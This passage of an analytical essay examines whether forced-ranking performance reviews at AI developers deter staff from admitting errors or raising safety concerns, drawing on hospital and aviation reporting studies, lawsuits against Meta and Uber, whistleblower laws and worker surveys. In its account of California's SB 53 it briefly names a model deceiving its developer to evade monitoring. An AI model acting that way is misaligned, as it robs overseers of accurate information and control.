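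Auditors were also more willing to admit their own slips in arithmetic (9.09) than errors of method (8.37), such as leaving out a necessary step. By analogy, an engineer may find it easier to admit loading the wrong file than choosing a test that could not have detected the danger. The second mistake reflects more on the engineer's judgment, which is part of what a rating measures.

### What a low error count means

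Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish a member for admitting an error or raising a concern. The idea owes much to a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units by the management scholar Amy Edmondson. More errors came to light in the units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* recounts that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

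Edmondson then had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without revealing the first results. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses told the researcher that mistakes were "natural and normal to document". Managers in the open units often discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake recalled, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Edmondson concluded that the number of reported errors depended on people's willingness to report them as well as on how many they made.

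In its simplest form, this means that

reported errors = actual errors × share of errors that staff report

Suppose that one ward makes 40 errors and reports 75 percent of them, while another makes 60 and reports 5 percent.

| Ward | Actual errors | Share reported | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Punitive | 60 | 5% | 3 |

A hospital director who saw only the last column would think the punitive ward ten times safer, although it made 50% more errors. The reports alone can't show which ward is safer. A ward that reports ten times as many errors as another makes fewer errors only if its staff report more than ten times as large a share of them. Edmondson's study covered only eight units, so it shows that such differences in reporting are plausible, but not exactly how large they were.

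An AI developer that wanted to test premise 3 would have the same problem. If it abolished ranking and incident reports doubled, staff might be making more mistakes or hiding fewer. To help tell which, it could plant known faults in test results and count how many of them staff reported. Researchers have done something similar with auditors, whose reviews rarely caught more than half of the planted errors, according to Gold and colleagues. The developer's test would measure how well staff notice and report other people's errors, but not whether they admit their own.

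Edmondson found that psychological safety varied between units of the same hospital, mostly depending on their doctors and nurse managers. She saw it as a characteristic of small groups, typically four to 20 people. Two teams at one AI developer could therefore differ greatly in how much they report, even under the same rating system. Researchers have also linked silence at work to how managers behave. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* (2026) lists several such practices, including abusive supervision, ignoring suggestions and treating dissent as disloyalty in evaluations and promotions. Managers can do all of these whether or not their employer ranks staff.

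A forced distribution makes it harder for a good manager to protect people who admit mistakes. Under a fixed standard, the manager can promise an employee, Ben, that an honest admission won't affect his rating. But if Ben and his colleague Chloe are almost equally good and only one of them can get a top rating, the manager needs a reason to choose between them. Ben's mistake is an obvious reason to choose Chloe, particularly in a calibration meeting where other managers are looking for reasons to favor their own staff. Ben may therefore doubt such a promise under a forced distribution, even if he trusts the manager.

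### Rewards for reporting nothing

The measurement problem gets worse when a company rewards low counts. Some employers pay a crew a bonus for each period without a recorded injury. If reporting a sprained wrist would cost each of ten workers $500, hiding it would save the crew $5,000. The bonus lowers the injury count both by encouraging people to work more carefully and by encouraging them to hide injuries and pressure anyone who doesn't.

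In research cited by Sloof and colleagues, more than a quarter of US construction workers said they had failed to report an injury, and fear of negative consequences was a main reason. Those consequences might include losing a bonus, but the figure doesn't separate that fear from fear of dismissal or of a supervisor's anger. Sloof and colleagues also cite the panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after an explosion in Texas City killed many people in 2005. Many workers told the panel that some incidents and near misses went unreported because people feared blame or retaliation. Staff at all five refineries doubted that colleagues reported minor incidents.

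Ranking gives Chloe a reason to expose Ben's mistake, but if their team earned a bonus for a clean record, she would lose money by exposing it. An AI lab that replaced ranking with this kind of bonus might find that colleagues help each other more and file fewer reports of any kind.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 public companies in the United States. Companies with more reports tended to receive fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argues that a large number of reports can mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily that the company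 has more of them.

Many executives nevertheless want few reports. According to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems, compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that their leaders had set a goal of zero reports. A company can easily reach this goal by not telling employees that the system exists, or by making them uncomfortable using it.

The link with fines doesn't prove that reports prevent trouble, since well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer violations. Many of the reports also concerned matters such as theft, harassment and accounting, which are unlike a faulty AI test. Still, companies that were growing rapidly or had weak governance used their reporting systems less, so a fast-growing AI developer has little reason to be reassured by having few incident reports.

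### How aviation protects people who report themselves

Aviation in the United States has a system that gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, started it in 1975 after an investigation of a 1974 crash revealed a lack of information sharing, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. Anyone can report a safety problem, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

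The reports go to NASA because the FAA expected people to report more if the regulator couldn't see who they were. According to NASA, its staff include retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and pass on urgent hazards. They also date-stamp the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and return it as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of that part except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA has never breached confidentiality, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

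The FAA also limits the punishment of people who report. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

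NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names included, so the protection mainly covers honest errors that didn't lead to an accident. Others can learn from these errors before anyone gets hurt.

This turns a report into a kind of insurance. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and expects a 20 percent chance that the FAA will find out from radar records and impose a $1,000 fine. Staying silent costs the pilot $200 on average, while filing a report takes perhaps half an hour. Ranking usually reverses the incentive, because an engineer who admits a mistake accepts a likely loss to avoid a smaller chance of a worse one.

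The waiver covers FAA penalties, but not an airline's decisions about pay and promotion. Confidentiality gives some protection against those decisions too, as long as the airline doesn't learn of the mistake another way. The FAA's guidance doesn't compare reporting before and after NASA took over, so it is unclear how much each protection adds to reporting.

NASA (2021) has discussed using the aviation reporting model in other fields, but an AI developer would find it hard to copy inside one company. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because there are many thousands of others. But if only one of ten engineers ran a particular test, a description of the test identifies that engineer to the manager. An outside body that collected reports from several developers could protect people's identities better, but it might be too slow for problems that have to be fixed within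 days.

### A faulty test three days before release

Suppose Ben runs the test that checks whether a new model refuses dangerous requests. On Tuesday, he discovers that he ran it on last month's version of the model, so nobody knows whether the new version would pass. The company plans to release the model on Friday, and Ben's manager has to submit performance ratings the same day. Repeating the test takes two days, and a failure would delay the release.

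Ben expects to lose five points if he tells the manager. Under the split, he would fall behind Chloe, and with bonuses like those at Meta he would receive $23,000 instead of $40,000. If he says nothing and somebody finds out before the ratings are final, he expects to fall to "needs improvement" and receive $10,000.

| What happens | Half-yearly bonus under the split | Half-yearly bonus under the fixed standard |
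|---|---|---|
| Ben admits the mistake on Tuesday | $23,000 | $40,000 |
| Ben stays silent and nobody finds out before the ratings are final | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Ben stays silent and somebody finds out before then | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Under the split, admitting the mistake would cost Ben $17,000, and being found out would cost him $30,000. Silence therefore costs him less on average unless the chance of discovery by Friday is above 57 percent ($17,000 divided by $30,000), and three days is a short time for anyone to find a mistake they don't know about. Under the fixed standard, Ben would keep his bonus if he admitted the mistake, so he would gain nothing by hiding it and taking even a small risk of discovery.

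These figures cover only Ben's bonus. He may care much more about avoiding the release of a dangerous model, and the company may have a legal duty to report some failures. Most of the auditors in the German experiment said they would probably report their own error shortly before publication, even in an office with a culture of blame. Ranking is more likely to affect engineers who can persuade themselves that the mistake probably doesn't matter. Ben could reason that last month's version passed and the new one is almost the same.

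Ben could also delay his report or try to fix the mistake himself. If he waited until Monday, the manager would have submitted the ratings and Ben would have six months to make up for the mistake, but the public would already be using the model. Or he could secretly repeat the test on Wednesday and Thursday. If the model passed, nobody would be in danger, but the company wouldn't learn how easily someone can test the wrong version, and another engineer might do the same before the next release. If it failed, Ben would have to explain on Thursday night why he hadn't spoken up on Tuesday.

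If Chloe finds the mistake instead, she would gain $17,000 by telling the manager, who would then know on Tuesday that the test was invalid. In this case, ranking makes the release safer. But if Ben expects rivals to look for his mistakes, he has a reason to keep his test records where Chloe can't see them, which would make his mistakes harder for her to find.

Suppose instead that a shared program loaded the old version for all ten engineers. If the manager deducted the same number of points from everyone, nobody would lose rank by reporting the mistake, but whoever spoke first would be the one who delayed the release. In experiments by Sloof and colleagues, workers often left it to a teammate to admit a mistake. In the first experiment, those who confessed alone bore about 85 percent of the team's punishment. Several engineers might likewise notice the problem and each wait for someone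 else to mention it.

If another team tested the wrong version, Ben won't lose rank by telling them. But he may need an afternoon to confirm the mistake, three days before his own ratings are due.

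## Disagreeing with the managers who set the ratings

Telling a manager that a decision is wrong carries a risk that reporting a rival's mistake doesn't, because the person who made the decision usually also rates the employee who objects.

Suppose Ben reruns his safety test on the right version of the model, and the model refuses 94 percent of dangerous requests. His manager thinks this is good enough for release, but Ben doesn't. They agree on the facts and nothing has gone wrong yet, so Ben has no incident to report. He can only argue that the manager's judgment is mistaken. If he loses the argument and writes to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, he becomes an external whistleblower. Many whistleblower laws also protect people who complain inside their company, but usually only if they report a breach of the law or a serious danger, and Ben's opinion that 94 percent is too low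 might not count as a report of either.

### A cheap form of retaliation

Suppose Dana, who scored 70 points, objects to the release, and her manager wants to punish her. Under the fixed standard, where 60 points meets expectations, the manager would have to explain why her work falls short. Under the 20/70/10 split, somebody has to get the bottom rating, so the manager only has to judge Dana slightly worse than Jon, who scored 68, and two managers could easily disagree about a two-point difference.

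The change costs the company nothing, because the number of bottom ratings and the total bonus bill stay the same. Jon benefits from it, and the other managers in the calibration meeting have little reason to defend Dana. Dismissing or demoting her would probably require approval from the personnel department, and her colleagues would notice. A low rating is less noticeable, because everyone gets a rating and colleagues often don't see each other's.

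A forced distribution also limits a vindictive manager. With only one bottom rating to give, the manager can't give it to both Dana and another critic, and has to spare Jon to punish Dana. A manager free to set any ratings could mark down three critics at once. Managers can retaliate through ratings with or without ranking, but ranking gives them a ready explanation for a low one.

The possibility of retaliation may keep people quiet. With bonuses like Meta's, falling from "excellent" to "needs improvement" would cost Dana $13,000 in half a year. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that objecting will lead to this drop, it costs her $2,600 on average, and she may get no bonus for being right.

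### What a count of low ratings can prove

One critic with a low rating proves very little under a forced distribution, since somebody had to get it. The ratings of many critics are better evidence. If a share p of all staff receive low ratings and n people raised concerns, the number of them who would be rated low by chance averages n × p, with a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation measures how far the number typically falls from its average. The table sets p at 17.5 percent, the middle of Meta's 2025 target range.

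| People who raised concerns | Expected low ratings | Standard deviation | Actual low ratings | Chance of at least this many without retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 3 | 25% |
| 100 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 30 | 0.15% |

In both rows, 30 percent of the people who raised concerns got a low rating. Chance would produce three out of ten about a quarter of the time. But 30 out of 100 is more than three standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce it only about once in 660 tries.

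Occasional retaliation is much harder to detect. If managers gave low ratings to one in ten of the critics who would not otherwise have received them, the share of critics with low ratings would rise from 17.5 to about 26 percent. The expected excess would reach three standard deviations only with about 190 critics, more than a single research group is likely to have.

The calculation assumes that people who raise concerns would otherwise be rated like everyone else, which could be wrong in either direction. Strong engineers may be more willing to object because they expect to find another job easily. If only 8 percent of critics would normally get low ratings, 17 out of 100 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number, even though it is close to the company's 17.5 percent. But a failing project may produce both complaints and poor ratings, and people who expect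 a bad review may raise a concern first in the hope of protection. Comparing critics with colleagues who had similar jobs and similar earlier ratings would reduce these problems. The calculation also treats the ratings as independent, which is wrong if twenty of the critics objected to the same decision by the same manager.

Only the employer has the records for such an audit. An employee who sues usually starts with just their own ratings, and has to use dates, documents and remarks to show that the ratings fell because of a complaint.

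### Baig v. Meta

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at Meta's WhatsApp, tried to show this in a lawsuit he filed in September 2025. The dispute concerns user data rather than the safety of AI models, but it involves performance reviews at a company that builds such models. In his complaint, which accompanies Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily*, Baig says his ratings fell as he kept raising concerns. The table gives his account, which no court has tested at trial.

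| Date | Rating or outcome | What Baig says he had done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2022 | "Exceeds Expectations" | Raised concerns with a supervisor about five times |
| October 2022 | "Needs Support" | Sent senior managers a document describing six security failures |
| February 2023 | "Consistently Meets Expectations" | Presented the failures to about ten executives |
| August 2024 | "Below Expectations" | Written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the failures and retaliation |
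| February 2025 | Dismissal for "poor performance" | Complained to two federal agencies and told Zuckerberg about the first complaint |

The most serious failure Baig's document described was that about 1,500 engineers could access WhatsApp users' data without leaving a trace. He alleges that one supervisor called the document "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and warned that a vice president would fire him for it. Three days later, another supervisor, who had praised him in June, criticized his performance for the first time.

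Baig says that the 2023 rating cost him a promotion worth $40,000 to $45,000 a year, a discretionary grant of about $600,000 in shares, and part of his bonus. But "Consistently Meets Expectations" is a middle rating, so an audit that looked only at low ratings would miss this kind of retaliation.

The managers said they objected to how Baig worked with other teams. According to the complaint, a supervisor told him in March 2023 that he would probably have received "Greatly Exceeds Expectations" if there had not been "any collaboration issues". Those issues and Baig's security warnings could have been the same conversations, since someone who keeps telling other teams that their systems are insecure may seem hard to work with, whether or not the warnings are correct. Baig alleges that a member of Meta's central security team told him his comments made the team look like "idiots", and that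 members of that team later gave his supervisor negative feedback. If people embarrassed by a warning also contribute to the rating of the person who gave it, a manager can lower that rating without inventing anything.

However, the retaliation Baig describes took effort. He says a supervisor held two or three extra meetings a week to criticize his work and wrote about fifty comments on a one-page document. Meta dismissed him in its February 2025 performance layoffs, but he says internal sources told him the company had to "go to extreme lengths to justify" including him.

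Baig also alleges that the review system led people to neglect security even when nobody retaliated. Frank on Fraud reports that an engineer told Baig he couldn't work on security solutions because "this company runs on PSC" (Meta's performance reviews). Baig accuses other teams of manipulating measurements of harm to users to improve their ratings. He also says that a supervisor had someone delete a report on the failure of WhatsApp's defenses against data scraping because it would make the supervisor's team "look bad to leadership". Reviews that give credit to individuals could produce all of this behavior without a forced distribution. An engineer whose review depends on new features has little reason to spend months preventing a theft that might never happen.

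Meta denies retaliating. Carl Woog, a vice president at WhatsApp, called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance makes distorted claims in public, according to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*. The company also disputes Baig's description of himself as head of security. It says he was a software engineering manager and that security specialists ranked above him.

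Meta gave CyberScoop letters from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that first examines such complaints. OSHA found that Baig hadn't made an initial case for retaliation. It thought he probably had no reasonable basis for believing that he was reporting violations of the relevant law. It also saw no likely link between his reports and how he was treated, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behavior. This reasoning is hard to apply when the alleged retaliation is criticism of his performance. Honest criticism would explain the dismissal, but treating retaliatory criticism as an independent explanation would help the employer. However, OSHA relied on documents that Baig had supplied, and its letter doesn't show that it ignored this possibility.

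The federal court has not decided whether Meta retaliated. Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees who report certain frauds or breaches of rules set by the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On March 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case without prejudice, so Baig could refile. Beeler held that he hadn't adequately alleged either that he reported breaches of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). According to the summary on Law360's case page, *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, Beeler dismissed the case because Baig's security reports didn't relate to internal accounting controls.

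Meta has asked Judge Beeler to permanently dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that Baig repeats theories the court has already rejected and still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of the reports that the law might protect. If Beeler agrees, the case will end without a finding on why Baig's ratings fell.

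Employees may not have to identify the exact law they think their employer broke. The U.S. Department of Labor's *SOX DIGEST PROTECTED ACTIVITY DEFINITIVELY AND SPECIFICALLY STANDARD* describes a decision that focused on whether the employee reasonably believed the conduct was illegal, rather than on how specific the report was. But to use Sarbanes-Oxley, an engineer at an AI developer who warned that a model could help someone build a weapon would have to connect the warning to fraud or SEC rules. Baig had at least warned executives about fines, lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission order.

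Good ratings may not protect people either. In a July letter to Meta, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about two researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who had given Congress information about risks to children. Their lawyers say that both consistently received "exemplary performance evaluations" before Meta dismissed them in 2026, citing reorganization. Each was reportedly the only person on his team to lose his job then. Meta dismissed Sevedge on May 20, the day its much larger layoffs took effect, so the date alone is weak evidence that it singled him out. If the lawyers are right, a company can remove a critic without giving him a bad rating first, although it can't blame poor performance if his ratings were good.

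### A changed rating at Uber

The engineer Susan Fowler described a more direct use of ratings in her 2017 blog post *Reflecting on One Very, Very Strange Year at Uber*. Soon after joining in late 2015, Fowler reported her manager for sexual harassment. HR told her that she could move to another team, or stay and probably receive a poor review from him. According to Fowler, one HR representative said a poor review wouldn't be retaliation because she had been given a choice.

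Fowler moved and later received a good review. She applied for another transfer, but managers told her that they had changed her review and score after the official calibration. The lower score blocked the transfer and made her ineligible for a graduate program at Stanford that Uber was paying for, though her manager said it had no real consequences.

Fowler complained about harassment, not product safety, and her account doesn't establish that her complaints caused the lower score. She suspected it was lowered to keep her on the team, because other teams were losing their female engineers and she overheard her manager boasting that he still had some. A manager can lower a rating to keep a good employee as well as to punish a troublesome one, and calibration doesn't protect employees from either if managers can change the result afterwards without telling them.

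Uber stopped ranking employees against each other later in 2017. In 2019, it agreed to pay $4.4 million to settle a federal investigation of sexual harassment and retaliation. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had found reasonable cause to believe that Uber allowed a culture of both. The finding supports Fowler's general account of the company, but it isn't a ruling on her score.

### Whether the law reaches a lowered rating

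An employee who is rated lower after objecting to a release is legally protected only if a law covers both the objection and the rating. Most of the relevant laws are clearer about dismissal than about ratings.

| Law or bill | Reports it protects | Does it reach a lowered rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US | Suspected fraud of certain kinds or breaches of SEC rules | Probably, if the rating affects the terms of employment |
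| SB 53, California | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, from certain safety staff | Not mentioned, but probably if the rating affects pay or promotion |
| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including AI | Yes, explicitly |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US bill | AI security flaws, dangers and breaches of federal law | Not mentioned, but the wording is broad |

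California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Ben's test of the wrong version wouldn't by itself count as a critical safety incident.

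SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ben probably qualifies because he tests models for dangerous behavior. A contractor, or an engineer who notices the same problem while building a shopping feature, probably doesn't. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law may therefore protect Ben's objection if he thinks that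 the model's failures could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if he thinks only that they would embarrass the company.

Courts would have to decide whether a lowered rating counts as retaliation, because the law doesn't list which acts are forbidden. In *Akers v. County of San Diego* (2002), a California appeals court held that a negative evaluation could be retaliation when it damaged a prosecutor's chances of promotion, but that mere criticism would not be. Under this test, a rating that reduces a bonus by $17,000 would probably count, while one that affects only the employee's reputation might not.

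The rules of proof in SB 53 could make a forced distribution less useful to a vindictive manager. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Saying that someone had to be last would be a poor defense for ranking Dana below Jon, because it doesn't explain why she was ranked last. If their scores were only two points apart, the developer might struggle to prove that it would have chosen her anyway. But Dana would first have to show that her report contributed to the rating, and the manager is unlikely to have left a written record of that.

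Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform officers and directors every quarter. A manager can't retaliate with a lower rating without knowing who made the report. Anonymity helps less with dissent, though, because an employee has often argued with the manager before turning to the channel. If an employee objected to a release on Tuesday and an anonymous report with the same argument arrived on Wednesday, the manager could easily guess who sent it.

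California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to a manager or a government agency. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a report, although the employer can rebut this. The 90-day window suits dismissals better than ratings, which come on a fixed schedule. If reports were spread evenly over the year, about half would come more than 90 days before the next ratings at a lab with two review cycles a year, and about three quarters would at a lab with one.

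The EU's Whistleblower Directive deals with ratings most directly, because it lists a negative performance assessment as a form of forbidden retaliation. If an employee shows in court that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report led to the harm, and the employer has to show that it had good grounds for its action. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover reports of breaches of that act from August 2, 2026. The directive only protects people who report breaches of EU law, so an employee who merely thinks a lawful release is unwise may not be protected.

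Many AI researchers in Europe work outside the EU, including those at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. British law protects workers from "any detriment" for making a protected disclosure, a phrase broad enough to include a lower rating. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

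US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because it covers reports to a supervisor as well as complaints to the government, it would protect some dissent within a lab. The bill forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or "in any other manner discriminate" against them in their terms of employment, which could include giving them a rating that affects pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, sponsors would have to introduce it again.

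### What AI developers promise their staff

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven AI developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The other six included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024, after reports that it had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it. The policy prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline.

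Other developers make narrower promises. Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report a possible violation of the code, company policies or the law. Meta's code also prohibits retaliation for reports made in good faith, a protection that Baig says he didn't receive. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 referred to protections for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This would offer little protection to an employee who disagrees with a manager about test results.

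Several developers have made a more specific commitment about ratings by signing the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter forbids retaliation, such as negative evaluations, against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. The ban doesn't cover workers who only argue with their managers, but the code also treats staff's freedom to challenge decisions about systemic risk as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

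Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version included a separate procedure for staff to anonymously report possible failures to comply with the policy to the executive in charge of it. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to reach the board if the report concerned that executive. Under such a procedure, Ben could report that the company had skipped a required test. He would have a weaker claim to protection if the company had run every test and he thought the passing score was too low.

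## Whether ranking explains silence at AI companies

Many people who work on AI say they have kept a concern to themselves, but there is little evidence that relative ranking is the main reason. Apart from the engineer in Baig v. Meta, two former Meta employees have described how performance reviews frightened staff, but neither says that this fear kept safety problems hidden. In surveys and other testimony, people more often cite shares, careers and the race between companies. Premise 4, that ranking has a large enough effect to matter beside these pressures, is hard to test because some of the pressures work through ratings.

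### How much silence there is

In October 2026, a survey by the marketing agency Movchan found that 82 percent of AI workers had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 percent feared losing shares in their company.

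The 82 percent figure probably overstates how often people hide safety problems. An engineer who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as one who repeatedly withheld dangerous test results. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping sites. And 72 percent of respondents said they would support a pause in AI capability, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. A marketing agency also gains publicity from a striking number.

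The survey may understate silence in another respect. The 82 percent excludes anyone who said nothing because they expected to be ignored rather than because they felt at risk.

The figure can't show how much ranking contributes without a comparison to similar companies that don't rank staff. Ranking might account for two percentage points if 80 percent of staff at those companies had stayed quiet, or 42 if only 40 percent had. The reasons people gave don't settle this either. At most 18 percent can have chosen their performance rating if each person could choose only one reason, but there is no such limit if they could choose several.

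The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports employees with concerns, has surveyed staff at the leading developers. Most didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was serious, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. No respondent was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it. This unanimity suggests that the sample was small. If 90 percent of all lab employees felt this way, a random sample of 20 would be unanimous about one time in eight, and a sample of 100 almost never would be.

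These answers suggest that people can stay silent without being afraid. An engineer who can't tell whether an odd result is dangerous, and doesn't know where to report it, may say nothing under any rating system. Ranking could make silence more likely if a false alarm lowers the engineer's standing among close rivals.

AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what stops people from speaking up, and includes trivial questions about the industry that outsiders would struggle to answer. AIWI has promised a report on the results, which could show how often staff mention ratings. But AIWI says it won't compare companies, so the report may not show whether people rated on a curve keep quieter than others.

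There are more records of people who did speak up. AIWI has published 22 of more than 70 cases, 6 involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. It asked the whistleblowers for comment but not the companies. As with the error counts in hospital wards, a high number of cases may only mean that more people were willing to report. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven cases at OpenAI, six at xAI, two at Meta and one at Anthropic. Meta's low number might mean that ranking keeps its staff quiet, or that journalists were more interested in OpenAI and xAI. Some of the sources weren't AI workers, such as federal employees who described how officials used xAI's Grok chatbot.

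Most of the six named people raised their concerns inside the company first. So did about 75 percent of the SEC's 2021 whistleblower award recipients, according to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). These figures leave out everyone who never spoke up. None of AIWI's case summaries mentions employee ratings, but that is only weak evidence against ranking as a cause of silence, because the cases concern what the companies did, not why other employees kept quiet.

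### Two accounts from Meta

Tijmen Blankevoort, a senior member of the team behind Meta's Llama models, complained about performance reviews when he left the company in 2025. "We are in a culture of fear," he wrote, blaming constant reviews and repeated layoffs for draining motivation and stifling creativity, according to NDTV's *"Metastatic Cancer": Meta AI Researcher Slams Company Culture In Exit Memo* (2025).

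Blankevoort later objected to how the press had presented his essay. According to AIWI's summary of his reply, he had described five problems at Meta: people feared reviews and dismissal every day, managers did little to build camaraderie, the company lacked good ways to run big projects, it moved people between teams too often, and it kept changing its vision. He blamed much of this on the AI race and on habits from ordinary software development that didn't suit research. He said Meta's leaders largely agreed with him and were already working on the problems.

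More than 100 employees wrote to support him. Even if all of them worked on the Llama team, which had nearly 2,000 people, they would be only a little over 5 percent of it. Others may have agreed but kept quiet, and people who disagreed had little reason to write.

The essay is good evidence that reviews frightened some of Meta's AI researchers. But Meta had dismissed about 5 percent of its staff a few months earlier, and people would probably have feared further layoffs even if the company had rated everyone against a fixed standard. Blankevoort described lost motivation and creativity, not hidden errors.

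Joshua Saxe worked on AI security at Meta from 2022 until February 2026. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, Saxe (2026) describes a company that measured everyone's work, even laptop repair. The measurements influenced bonuses, promotions and dismissals. People "metric-hacked constantly" to look good at review time, and he roughly estimates that 20 percent of them had to leave each year.

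Saxe's worst months there began when he gave work away. He had started a project to use language models for content moderation, and it grew into a department. When other senior engineers joined, he handed his part to them because he thought delegating was a virtue, which left him with no work of his own to show. His manager became alarmed, and Saxe cried in a meeting one Saturday. He saved his rating by moving to the security department. His experience shows how helping colleagues can hurt the helper, but crediting people for their individual work explains this without a ranking curve. A manager who compared Saxe's own output with a fixed standard would have been just as alarmed.

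His account doesn't suggest that people were generally silent. He says any engineer could give blunt, polite feedback to anyone, though how far it reached depended partly on the engineer's prestige, contacts and level. He brought security work into the Llama project by reading the team's posts and messaging its members.

But Saxe says he always received the rating "greatly exceeds", so he had less to fear than most. He also says colleagues began to shun people who seemed likely to fail, so those people got fewer invitations to meetings. Such a person might notice a problem in an AI model and have almost nobody to tell.

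### Accounts that blame other things

At xAI, the problem seems to have been inaction more than silence. Former employees told the *Washington Post* that safety teams "repeatedly warned management" that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children, according to AIWI's summary of the report. xAI's safety department had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Current and former staff also said that much depended on the owner, Elon Musk. He pushed a measure of how long people used the products, and delayed a release of Grok because of a gap in its knowledge of the video game Baldur's Gate. Workers reported working 12 to 16 hours a day and being ordered to answer messages within 30 minutes. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in 2025, xAI's lawyers admitted to legislators that outdated instructions had led the chatbot to put engagement ahead of safety. If managers decide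 which warnings to act on based on the owner's priorities, changing the rating system would make little difference.

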